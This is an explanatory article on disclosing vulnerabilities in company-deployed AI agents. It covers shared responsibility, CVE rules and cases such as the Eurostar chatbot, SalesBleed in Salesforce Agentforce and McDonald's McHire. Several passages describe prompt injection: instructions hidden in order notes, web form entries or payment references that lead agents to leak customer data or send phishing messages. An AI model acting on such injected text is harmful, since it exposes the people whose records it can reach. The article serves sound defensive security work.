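# Disclosing Vulnerabilities in AI Agents That Companies Have Deployed

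## Who stands behind a deployed agent, and how flaws are reported

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the people responsible for a computer system, and later the public, about a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Researchers, software companies and governments have been developing its conventions since the late 1980s, mostly for ordinary software, where one company makes a product, an outsider finds a flaw, and the company fixes it. Companies now also run AI agents, in which a language model reads inputs and acts through tools such as email, databases or code execution. Many of these companies rent the model from one firm, buy the surrounding software from another, and add their own settings and data. A researcher who finds a way to exploit such an agent has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, and whether to name the company that runs it.

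### The companies behind one agent

Suppose an online furniture retailer puts a support agent on its website. The agent runs on a platform that a software vendor sells to hundreds of shops. The platform sends each customer message to a language model that a third company trains and serves. The model's output may be an answer or a request to use a tool, such as to look up an order, change a delivery address or pay a refund. The retailer has connected those tools to its order records, which hold names, addresses and purchase histories. The customer sees a single chat window with the retailer's logo.

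The model provider trains and serves the model. The platform vendor sells the product or framework in which the agent runs. The deployer, in this case the retailer, configures the agent and runs it for its own customers. Each can fix some flaws but not others.

| Party | What it controls | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and built-in safeguards | How readily the model acts on an attacker's text, for every company that uses the model |
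| Platform vendor | The code that assembles prompts, checks permissions and calls tools | Bugs in that code and unsafe default settings, for every shop on the platform |
| Retailer (deployer) | The agent's instructions, its tools, and the records those tools can reach | Its own agent only: it can narrow access, require staff approval for refunds, or switch the agent off |
| Customers and other people in the records | What they type or hand over | Nothing |

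Real arrangements are messier because several parties can share responsibility. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), a proposal from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), works through a case very close to the retailer's. An attacker uses prompt injection (text placed where an agent will read it, which the agent then treats as instructions) to get past a customer chatbot's safeguards and extract personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the platform provider for keeping tenants' systems separate. The application developer is accountable for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organization is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for handling the incident. CoSAI expects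 that, without an agreed division of responsibility, the model provider will blame the configuration, the cloud provider will blame its tenant, and the application team will blame the limits of the model.

CoSAI's "application developer" could be either the platform vendor or the retailer, depending on what the retailer bought. If the retailer bought a finished service, CoSAI makes the service's developer responsible for the system prompt (the standing instructions that set the agent's role and limits). If the retailer built the agent on a platform, it is responsible for the system prompt itself. Responsibility for retrieved documents, such as the order notes the agent looks up, also depends on the contract. These documents are one of the main routes for prompt injection, but for agents built on a platform, CoSAI marks responsibility for them as "shared". That is hard to reconcile with its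 principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. An outside researcher usually cannot see which arrangement the retailer has.

The people in the table's last row carry most of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, gives users a significant role in security, on the grounds that the possible damage grows with the permissions they have granted. That reasoning applies to someone who installs an assistant on their own laptop, but a furniture shop's customers grant no permissions to the shop's agent. Some people in the shop's order records, such as someone who received a sofa as a gift, may never have even opened the chat.

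### Prompt injection, and why the model may not be at fault

Prompt injection got its name in 2022. The attacker either types the text into the conversation (direct injection) or leaves it in an email, web page or document that the agent will process later (indirect injection). At the furniture shop, an attacker could put the text in an order's free-text delivery note, where it could take effect when the agent next opens that order.

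*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes prompt injection to how developers put prompts together. An application joins the developer's instructions and outside content into one stretch of text. The model then predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all of that text, and nothing in the process enforces a boundary between instructions and content. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone enters database commands into a form field on a website. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database handle the field's contents as data, whatever they are. David C argues that language models have no equivalent and may never get one, so the people who build and run these systems should concentrate on making attacks rarer and less damaging. When the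 model can call tools, they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

Two shops can therefore use the same version of the same model while only one has a serious vulnerability. Suppose the first shop's agent can look up only the logged-in customer's orders, and ordinary code outside the model enforces that limit. The second shop's agent has a search tool that covers the whole order table. An attacker who injects the same sentence at both shops gains little at the first but gets other people's addresses at the second. The second shop may have been safe until it added the search tool. The Frontier Model Forum similarly compares a tightly sandboxed agent with one that has broad access to files and stored credentials.

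Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around it), the tools, and the environment it runs in. It warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a fault in any of the other three. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in saying so, but one of the clearer examples comes from its own products. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that the Claude for Chrome browser extension did not check whether a click came from the user, so another extension could trigger some of its built-in tasks. Retraining the model would not fix this conventional programming error.

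The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar hypothetical failure in a setting much like the retailer's. A support agent retrieves account information and relies on a third-party scheduling component. The organization gives that component broad access at start-up and never checks again. Even if the model has no weakness, an attacker who takes over the component can reach account functions, and from there the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

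Vulnerabilities can also originate in a shared platform, where one weakness can expose many deployers at once, including careful ones. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a set of weaknesses called SalesBleed in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, that let attackers use prompt injection to access customer records.

### How researchers report ordinary flaws

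Now suppose the problem lay in the retailer's web-shop software, which thousands of shops install on their own servers. The researcher writes privately to the software's vendor with enough detail for the vendor to confirm the problem. The vendor checks the report and decides how urgent it is. Both sides then keep the matter private, under an embargo, while the vendor writes and tests a fix. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability, its severity and the remedy. The researcher can then publish a fuller account, and the shops install the update. This process is called coordinated disclosure, though many people still use the older name, responsible disclosure. *Understanding CVD*, from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, divides it into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation,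 public awareness, and deployment of the fix.

The current official advice is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. It suggests that vendors acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days, let the researcher check the fix, and publish the advisory where anyone can read it without a login. The agencies do not treat a longer embargo as safer, because attackers may find the same vulnerability independently and each additional party who knows about it makes a leak more likely. The risk of a leak matters a good deal for agents, which tend to involve more parties.

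Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise between two simpler practices. One is permanent secrecy, in which the vendor fixes the problem quietly or not at all, and nobody outside hears of it. Secrecy avoids publishing details that would help attackers before users are protected. But a shop that doesn't know about a vulnerability has little reason to update quickly. CISA advises vendors against silent fixes, citing CERT/CC's observation that far fewer users install them. Secrecy also removes most of the outside pressure on a vendor that would rather do nothing.

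The opposite practice is to publish the full details of a flaw immediately. In the 1990s, researchers tired of vendors ignoring their private reports began doing this on public mailing lists, the best known of which was Bugtraq, founded in 1993. Publication forced vendors to act and let users know they were at risk, but it also informed attackers, often before a fix was available.

By then, an institution called CERT/CC supported the private route. The US Defense Department's research agency set it up after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted thousands of computers in November 1988. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, published by CERT/CC, dates the organization's work on coordinating disclosures to its founding. There is some evidence that outside reporting works. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites studies in which third-party disclosure improved security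 and led to much faster patches. The finding on patches dates from 2010, long before companies deployed agents of this kind, and *FLARE-AI* adds that existing disclosure processes lack precedents for many cases specific to machine learning.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID is a public identifier for one vulnerability in one or more products. A researcher, a vendor and a shop's security staff can use it to be sure they are discussing the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs, each within a defined scope, and many vendors are CNAs for their own products.

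A disclosure policy is an organization's published rules for receiving reports. It covers where to send them, what testing the organization allows, and what researchers can expect in return. Many policies include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no disclosure channel.

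A bug bounty is a disclosure policy that pays for eligible reports. The money attracts people who would otherwise test something else, and the eligibility rules steer them towards the problems the company wants to hear about.

A coordinator is a neutral body, such as CERT/CC, that passes reports between finders and affected companies. Researchers may bring one in because a vendor does not answer, because one vulnerability affects many companies, or, as CERT/CC notes, because they are new to the process.

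### Why one vendor, one product and one patch is the wrong picture

CERT/CC sets out who does what in each phase, and the deployer comes in late. The researcher reports to the vendor, and the vendor prepares the patch. The deployer then receives the advisory, decides how urgent the fix is, and installs it. The researcher and deployer can contact each other directly but don't have to. The scheme is somewhat flexible because CERT/CC allows one organization to play several roles, but it adapts less well when the faulty part is a permission that only the deployer can change.

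From the chat window, the researcher can tell only that the furniture shop's agent gave out a stranger's address, which isn't enough to know whom to notify. The retailer may have connected too broad a search tool. The platform may lack a permission check, in which case hundreds of other shops lack it too. The model may be unusually likely to act on injected text, or all three may be true. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the architecture of agents can hide what caused a particular action, even from organizations that hold the logs, and an outsider has much less information. Telling only the retailer may leave the other shops exposed, while telling only the platform vendor may leave this shop's customers exposed while the vendor investigates.

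Researchers normally publish a vulnerability when the patch is ready. Here the retailer might cut off the search tool the same afternoon, while the platform vendor might need weeks to add a check. The model provider could make the attack harder with each new model but, if David C is right, could never call it fixed, so an embargo that lasts until all three have finished might never end.

Whoever publishes the flaw must also decide whom to name. An ordinary advisory names the product, because the people who run it need to act. Here, other shops would be alerted if the advisory named the platform. Naming the retailer would tell its customers that their addresses may have leaked, but it would also tell attackers which website to try. In a real case from July 2026 that resembles the invented one, the firm Rein Security reported a chain of vulnerabilities in a major retailer's AI shopping assistant.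 The headline of SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) does not name the retailer, so a shopper who saw it could not tell whether it was about a shop they use.

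## What counts as a vulnerability in a deployed agent

Researchers and companies often disagree about whether there is anything to report, before they even get to timing or names. If a shopper gets the furniture retailer's agent to read out a stranger's address, almost anyone would call that a vulnerability. Getting it to write a rude limerick could embarrass the retailer, but fewer people would call that a vulnerability. Most disputes are about cases between these two.

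### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

*FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazards and vulnerabilities are both sets of conditions that may lead to an incident, and the terms differ mostly in who uses them. Safety engineers talk about hazards, while security professionals talk about vulnerabilities when they mean threats to software.

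Those definitions suit the paper's proposed reporting form, which accepts everything, but they are less useful for deciding whether a particular report describes a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, contain a narrower definition: one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. At the furniture shop, a stranger could compromise confidentiality by reading an order, integrity by changing the delivery address, and availability by knocking the agent offline. The definition also has a second version, a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Apart from the word "security", that is nearly *FLARE-AI*'s definition of a flaw.

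The term "hazard" is more useful if it's defined a little more narrowly than in *FLARE-AI*, as a condition that nobody can exploit until something else changes. At the furniture shop, the limerick is only a flaw. An agent that obeys text in delivery notes is only a hazard while it can't look anything up. Connecting the broad order search makes this a vulnerability, and once somebody uses it to get addresses, the shop has an incident.

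How a problem is classified determines where it can be reported and whether the report is accepted. *FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 reporting channels and found that the ones Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run for security researchers cover vulnerabilities, as does CERT/CC's. CISA's form is for security incidents, and OpenAI has a separate form for safety incidents. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, and its vulnerability program accepts three of them. In its *Responsible Disclosure Exceptions*, Amsterdam's Schiphol airport excludes breaches of best practice, such as weak password rules, and some kinds of script injection that can't harm other users.

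Bounty payments and CVE IDs both depend on whether a report is judged to describe a vulnerability. A bounty program doesn't pay for a report it has closed as out of scope, and CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign an ID only after determining that a vulnerability exists. If a platform vendor decides there is no vulnerability, it has no advisory to write, and the other companies on the platform may hear nothing unless the researcher publishes alone.

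### Boundaries and policies

One test for a vulnerability is whether the attacker crossed a security boundary, for instance by reading another user's data, taking an action reserved for staff, or running code in someone else's browser. The other is whether the system violated a stated or implied policy. The policy test covers more cases, and people disagree about its results more often.

*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) mentions two earlier cases that show the difference. Security testers got Snapchat's My AI to share harmful content by presenting their requests as storytelling. That presumably broke a content policy, but it didn't give them access to anyone's account. Lenovo's virtual agent leaked live session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Anyone who holds such a cookie may be able to act as that user, so the Lenovo case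 meets both tests.

The boundary test is easier to apply, but it assumes that somebody set a boundary. Suppose the furniture retailer connected the search tool without deciding who may look up which orders. The agent then has no access rule to break, and someone applying the test very literally would find nothing wrong with it giving out strangers' addresses. The CVE definition covers this case because it includes violations of an "implicit" policy. The shop's customers never agreed to let strangers look them up, and the shop would surely confirm that if asked.

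Implied policies can also be read too broadly, since a researcher could claim that nearly any bad answer violates one. The CVE Program limits this by requiring that the violated policy be a security policy. If the retailer's agent promises a customer 90% off a wardrobe, but the promise has no effect at the checkout, the retailer has an embarrassing transcript and perhaps a dispute with the customer. If the agent also issues a working discount code, the customer has made it take an action it should have refused, and the flaw starts to look like a vulnerability.

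### How CNAs decide

Section 4.1 of the CNA rules is perhaps the closest thing the field has to a shared written standard. It consists mostly of recommendations (marked SHOULD) and permissions (marked MAY), so CNAs have a good deal of discretion.

Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not count conditions or behaviors as vulnerabilities if they have no security impact. The rule's examples of impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, or another violation of security policy. Suppose a customer gets the retailer's agent to reveal its system prompt. If the prompt only tells the agent to be polite and recommend products, the customer has gained no access, and there is no vulnerability. But if a developer has put the password to the order database in the prompt, the same trick gives the customer access to the database. "System prompt disclosure" is therefore not a very useful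 category by itself, because its seriousness depends on what the prompt contains.

Rule 4.1.3 covers settings, which matter a lot for agents. CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially defaults that cause surprising or poorly documented behavior or that attackers can exploit directly. They should not treat an authorized user's changes to the defaults as vulnerabilities if those changes are well documented or commonly understood.

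The furniture shop's platform might ship its search tool with access to every order. If the retailer turns the tool on without changing any settings, the platform has an insecure default. Alternatively, the platform might limit searches to the logged-in customer's own orders, and the retailer's administrator might remove that limit, despite a clear warning, to help people who have lost their order numbers. Under rule 4.1.3.5, the administrator's choice should not count as a vulnerability, even though an attacker gets the same customer addresses in both cases.

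The difficult case is a default that is both dangerous and documented. CNAs *should* count a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation (4.1.3.3), but they *may* decline to if it is consistently well documented and widely known (4.1.3.4). A platform vendor could leave the search tool unrestricted by default, publish a page warning that retrieved text can steer the agent, and argue that 4.1.3.4 applies. A good reply is that a warning deep in the developer documentation does not make a setting widely known among furniture shops. The CVE Program expects decisions about defaults to be complicated and disputed more often than others. If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning an ID (4.4.3).

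Under Rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not treat bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. A filter that scans messages for injected instructions is one such technique, since nobody expects it to catch every phrasing. A customer who rewords a request until it gets through the retailer's filter has not found a vulnerability. But if the filter stops checking messages whenever the server is busy, the exception applies because the implementation is at fault.

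It is less clear whether this rule covers a model's own training to resist prompt injection. David C thinks models may never reliably separate instructions from data, which suggests that this training is inherently imperfect. If the rule applies, getting the model to obey injected text would not be a vulnerability by itself, and the CNA would look at what the injected text allowed the attacker to do. At the furniture shop, the CNA would find an order search with no permission check. That result seems sensible, though it leaves the model provider responsible for very little.

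Flooding the agent with requests to exhaust its capacity is normally not a vulnerability, although failing to put common defenses in place may be (4.1.5). When several conditions cause a problem only in combination, CNAs should count them as one vulnerability (4.1.10), so the untrusted delivery note and the overbroad search tool would probably count as one.

### The Eurostar chatbot

Eurostar, which runs high-speed trains between London and continental Europe, had a chatbot on its website in 2025 that answered general questions. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, a researcher at the British security firm Pen Test Partners started looking at how the chatbot worked while planning a trip from London. Ross Donald, the firm's head of core penetration testing, reported four findings.

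On each turn the browser sent the whole conversation back to Eurostar's server, but the server verified only the newest message. A user could therefore alter earlier messages and get them past the guardrails (the checks meant to block unsuitable requests). Donald then used prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He also found that the chat window displayed formatted output from the model without cleaning it, so a user could make code run in their own browser. Security researchers call this self-XSS, to distinguish it from ordinary XSS (cross-site scripting), in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser as if it came from the website. The server also did not properly check the IDs of conversations and messages. Donald thought the last two flaws together might let one user's code appear in another user's chat, but he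 did not test this.

Pen Test Partners emailed Eurostar on 11 and 18 June 2025 and received no answer. On 7 July the firm's managing partner, Ken Munro, contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn. About a week later Munro was still being directed to the disclosure program that the firm had already used, and on 31 July the firm learned that Eurostar had no record of the report. These dates come from Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, a summary of The Register's coverage.

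Eurostar had outsourced its reporting channel around the time the first email arrived. An earlier version of its *Responsible Disclosure* gave researchers an email address, which Eurostar later replaced with a link to a separate website. Donald wondered publicly how many other reports had gone missing in the move. In its *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to automatically give each report a unique reference number that both sides can use to track it. A number would not have made anyone at Eurostar read the email, but when none arrived, Pen Test Partners would have known within minutes that something was wrong.

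Pen Test Partners says that during the LinkedIn exchange, Eurostar's head of security suggested the firm's persistence might be blackmail. Donald wrote in the firm's post that blackmail requires a threat and nobody had made one. Eurostar's policy offers no payment for reports, and it does reserve a right to deal with "attack and extortion attempts". But the researchers had used the published channel first and turned to LinkedIn only after nearly a month without a reply.

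SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email. Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December 2025, a little over six months after its first report. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar had "even fully fixed every issue".

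In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, a Eurostar spokesperson said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that "no sensitive customer data was at risk", because a customer login protects all such data. Eurostar described the chatbot as experimental and said that it had dealt promptly with issues found in early testing. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the unanswered emails, but nothing in the researchers' account contradicts the statement about customer data. Donald wrote that the prompt injection had not exposed other users' data.

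### Were the findings vulnerabilities?

Hackread called some of the findings in the Eurostar report critical, and City AM put "left customers exposed" in its headline. Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language-model applications, argued in a published rebuttal that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. He argued that a vulnerability requires a crossed security boundary and a demonstrated impact, and that the report showed neither. His verdict would have been different if the report had shown, for example, access to another user's chats or bookings, an unauthorized refund, or code running in another user's session.

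The table sets D'Angelo's view of each finding beside a reading of the CNA rules.

| Finding | D'Angelo's view | Under section 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The server verified only the latest message | It matters only if the guardrail protects data or privileged actions | A specific implementation fault, so 4.1.6 does not rule it out, but 4.1.2 does unless the bypass leads to some security impact |
| The chatbot revealed its system prompt and model name | Prompts are not secrets, and Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs | No security impact (4.1.2), unless the prompt held something like a password |
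| Code could run in the user's own chat window | A real web bug of low severity | Borderline, because the weakness is real but the demonstrated effect reached only the tester |
| The server did not properly check conversation and message IDs | Potentially serious, but with no demonstrated effect on other users | Depends on how much evidence a CNA wants for an untested attack |

D'Angelo has a professional stake in how people rank AI security problems, though it is unclear how that might bias D'Angelo's views. One might expect the maker of a testing tool to want more findings taken seriously, not fewer. Pen Test Partners sells security testing and gains from the publicity that a well-known name brings.

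D'Angelo has the better argument on the first two findings. The chatbot answered general questions and had no access to bookings, so a user who got around its guardrails could do little more than change the text it produced. The two sides mostly agree about the facts of the third finding. Donald never claimed to have run code in anyone else's browser, and D'Angelo accepts that Eurostar should have fixed the bug.

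The fourth finding is harder to classify. D'Angelo's demand for demonstrated impact is stricter than the CVE Program's definition, which requires only a weakness that someone *can* exploit. CNAs have to judge whether the evidence is sufficient and reasonable, and it can be both without a completed attack. Demanding a full demonstration on a live service also penalizes researchers who act with restraint. Eurostar told researchers in its policy not to put customer data at risk, and Pen Test Partners did not try to open other users' conversations. A less careful tester might have found stronger evidence. Still, Donald wrote of a "clear path" to an attack on other users, when "possible" would have been a better word. The attack depended on how Eurostar stored chats and whether it ever showed them to anyone else, and he had not established either point.

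In two disclosures from 2026, the attack reaches someone other than the attacker, a step that was missing at Eurostar, which leaves little room to dispute that the flaws are vulnerabilities. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the chatbot of the researchers' own bank. The chatbot could read customer data and trigger actions. An attacker could hide code in the reference text of a payment, and a customer who later asked the chatbot to list recent transactions could lose control of their banking session. The researchers reported the problem privately, and a fix followed quickly. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT that let malicious shared links run code in other people's signed-in sessions and read their private conversations.

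Donald's stronger argument was that the greater risk would come if Eurostar later let the chatbot reach personal data or account details, for example to handle bookings. That is a good reason to fix the weaknesses early, and D'Angelo called the recommended repairs sound. But Donald was describing a hazard in the narrow sense, because Eurostar would have to add a feature before an attacker could do much harm. A reporting form that accepts only vulnerabilities gives researchers a reason to call hazards vulnerabilities too, and the resulting dispute over the word hinders the repair.

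Low severity does not excuse Eurostar's handling of the report. The company overlooked the email rather than reading it and judging the findings minor. It would have overlooked an email about exposed passenger records just as easily.

### When "working as intended" is a fair reply

A vendor may reject a report by saying that its product is working as intended, and sometimes that is correct. An agent that reveals a harmless system prompt, or gives a silly answer that affects only the person who asked for it, is behaving much as language models do. The reply is also fair when the retailer's administrator has removed a search limit despite a clear warning, because the platform vendor can't prevent that without taking away an option that other shops may use safely.

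The reply is weaker when a feature does what its designers wanted but for the wrong person. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes work by Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the bug bounty company Intigriti. Many customer-service chatbots can email a customer a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire found that some did not properly check who was asking, so an outsider could pose as a customer and have the company send a phishing message from its trusted address. The companies meant the chatbots to send transcripts, but not to let strangers email other people in their name. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bounties from a few weekends of testing customer-service chatbots, so some companies evidently pay for findings of this general kind.

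The reply can also move a known risk onto deployers who can't deal with it. Imagine that the furniture shop's platform vendor knows that delivery notes can steer the agent. It offers no setting to keep the notes away from the model or to narrow the order search, but its documentation mentions that prompt injection is possible. When a researcher shows that a stranger can read customers' addresses, the vendor points to the documentation and closes the report. The retailer did not choose this behavior and can prevent it only by switching off the search tool or the whole agent. Without an advisory, it may not learn that anyone has shown the attack to work.

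A reasonable test is whether the retailer could have learned about the specific risk from what the vendor published and avoided it with the settings the vendor provides. A general warning about prompt injection doesn't meet the first condition, because the retailer can't learn from it that this product, set up in this way, lets strangers read orders. If there is no safer setting, the vendor is treating its own design problem as the retailer's configuration problem. Even if the vendor meets both conditions, the retailer still needs to hear about the report, because the people in its order records had no say in the settings.

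The behavior a vendor can fairly call intended may also change. Under rule 4.1.13, CNAs may recognize new vulnerabilities as technology and expectations shift. The CVE Program's examples include encryption methods that faster computers made insecure, and protocols that send data as plain text, which people came to see differently. Agents that act on untrusted text with full access to customer records could also come to be seen as vulnerable. The rules give a vendor's opinion more weight when it confirms a vulnerability than when it denies one. CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability (4.1.1), but section 4.1 doesn't recommend that they agree when a supplier says it has none, and a researcher who disagrees can dispute the decision.

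## Who should be notified

Once a researcher is confident that a stranger can read the furniture shop's orders, they have to decide where to send the report. Several companies may be able to act on it, and others may be exposed without knowing it.

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is to tell whoever can fix the flaw. This limits how many people know about it and gets the details to engineers who can use them. For ordinary software that is the vendor, but for the retailer's agent it may be any of three companies, and the researcher usually can't tell which. The rule also leaves out companies that can't fix the flaw but could protect themselves, such as another shop that could turn off its own search tool until the platform vendor has finished the repair.

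Another option is to tell everyone exposed, mostly out of fairness. People whose addresses may leak should not be the last to hear, and some could use the warning, for instance by being suspicious of a phone call about their sofa delivery. But most of them can do very little before there is a fix, and a warning to that many people will probably reach an attacker too. The researcher also has no list of the shop's customers and could get one only by exploiting the flaw on a large scale, so telling customers has to be mainly the shop's job.

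Telling the retailer first lets it act quickly and check its logs for signs that someone has already used the flaw. The retailer is also a paying customer, so the platform vendor may take its complaint more seriously than a stranger's. But the other shops then depend on the retailer to pass the report on, and it has little reason to do so once it has switched off its own search tool. A furniture shop is also less likely than a software company to have someone who can understand the report, and even a large deployer may miss a report, as Eurostar did.

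Finally, the researcher can go through a coordinator such as CERT/CC. This helps most when the researcher can't tell whose flaw it is. But it adds another party and some delay, and CERT/CC can't order anyone to act. If the retailer and the platform vendor both reply within the hour, a coordinator has little to do.

These rules conflict less than they seem to, because they can apply at different times. A researcher can first notify the companies that can act immediately, then issue the wider warning once there is a fix.

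### What finders promise in their own policies

Some companies that look for flaws in other firms' products publish rules for reporting what they find. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the AI security firm Mindgard notifies the organization best positioned to address a vulnerability, which it calls the "Responsible Organization". Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, contacts the affected vendor under its *Coordinated Disclosure Policy*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities that OpenAI finds in commercial and open-source software, including products it uses itself.

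| | Mindgard | Zenity | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | The organization best positioned to address the vulnerability | The vendor | The vendor or open-source maintainer |
| If nobody answers | At least three attempts over 30 days or more | A second attempt after 15 days | OpenAI may go to other bodies or to the public |
| Coordinator | Possible once those attempts have failed | No provision | Possible without the vendor's consent |
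| Other deployers | No separate step | No separate step | No separate step |

Mindgard's term, "Responsible Organization", suits agents best because it isn't limited to vendors. The firm also accepts hardened system prompts, input filters and changes to what an agent retrieves as possible remedies. A retailer can often make those changes itself, so it could be the Responsible Organization. But the term is singular, so if the retailer and the platform vendor both need to act, someone following the policy literally would have to pick one. The policy also gives a publication deadline of 90 days in one passage and 30 in another, so a coordinator brought in after a month of silence might have two months to reach the company or no time at all.

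Zenity refuses to use any reporting channel that would bind it to confidentiality. Confidentiality terms are usually debated because they restrict publication, but they can also restrict who is warned. A researcher who signs a non-disclosure agreement with the platform vendor may later be unable to tell the companies that deployed the agent. Zenity says its aim is to protect end users, yet it relies on the vendor to pass any information on to them. It reserves the right to depart from its usual timetable when it believes users' interests require it.

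OpenAI leaves itself the most room to involve third parties. It may share a report with CERTs (teams that handle computer security problems, often for a whole country), CISA, or similar bodies abroad, as well as or instead of the vendor. Its policy lists conditions for going public, such as active exploitation or a vendor that doesn't respond or is unlikely to take appropriate action. But the policy says OpenAI may take the more limited step of telling one of these bodies only in "certain circumstances", without listing them, so a vendor can't predict when this will happen.

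OpenAI's disclosure staff also check whether the company itself uses the affected product, and alert the relevant internal teams if it does. This is sensible, but it gives one deployer a head start over all the others. The number of reports may also grow a good deal. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which announced the policy, said the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones. A firm that sends reports in bulk is less likely to work out the right recipients for each, so its default choice of recipients will matter more.

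### SalesBleed: telling only the platform vendor

Zenity followed the vendor-first approach with SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses in Salesforce's Agentforce. Many companies have a website form where potential customers can leave their details, which go straight into the company's customer database. An attacker could hide instructions in a form entry. When the company's agent later processed the entry, it could send customer data to the attacker without anyone clicking on anything. 三村 (2026) adds in the Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that an attacker could use the agent to post phishing messages in Slack.

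According to Poireault, Zenity reported the vulnerability to Salesforce in June 2026, Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August, and Zenity published on 24 September. Poireault doesn't mention any earlier warning to the companies that used Agentforce, or anything they had to do. Salesforce had repaired a control in its own service that was supposed to stop data from leaving through links, so its customers presumably had no update to install. Telling only the vendor worked well in this respect, because a single repair protected every deployer and thousands of companies didn't have to keep the vulnerability secret.

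Deployers still had a reason to investigate, however, because someone could have planted instructions in their databases before the fix on 18 August. To find out, somebody had to search each company's records and the agent's logs. If a company first heard of the problem on 24 September, 37 days after the fix, some of its logs may already have expired.

Deployers were given more advice about ForcedLeak, an earlier Agentforce vulnerability. The Hacker News (2025) reported recommendations to enforce Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses, check existing sales leads for unusual instructions, and clean data from untrusted sources. Checking existing leads would have been just as useful after SalesBleed, because it could reveal attacks made before the repair.

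Deployers on other platforms may be exposed to similar attacks. Itay Ravia, who leads the research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, which his group had disclosed in a Microsoft product. Zenity said of SalesBleed that the same risk exists in any agent that reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and can reach sensitive data. Neither Zenity nor Salesforce could list all the companies that run such agents, so publishing was the only practical way to reach them.

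### Paradox.ai and McDonald's: telling both at once

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a recruitment site made by Paradox.ai where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site, which they describe in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*. They guessed the very weak password of an old test account, then found that the system did not check whether logged-in users were allowed to see the records they requested. They concluded that anyone in their position could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants.

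Carroll and Curry found no public security contact, and on its security page Paradox.ai only told readers not to worry about security. They emailed whomever they could find, and reached both companies at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June. McDonald's replied 38 minutes later and asked for technical details. An hour and three quarters after the first message, the password no longer worked. The next evening, after the researchers had asked again, Paradox.ai confirmed that it had resolved the issues.

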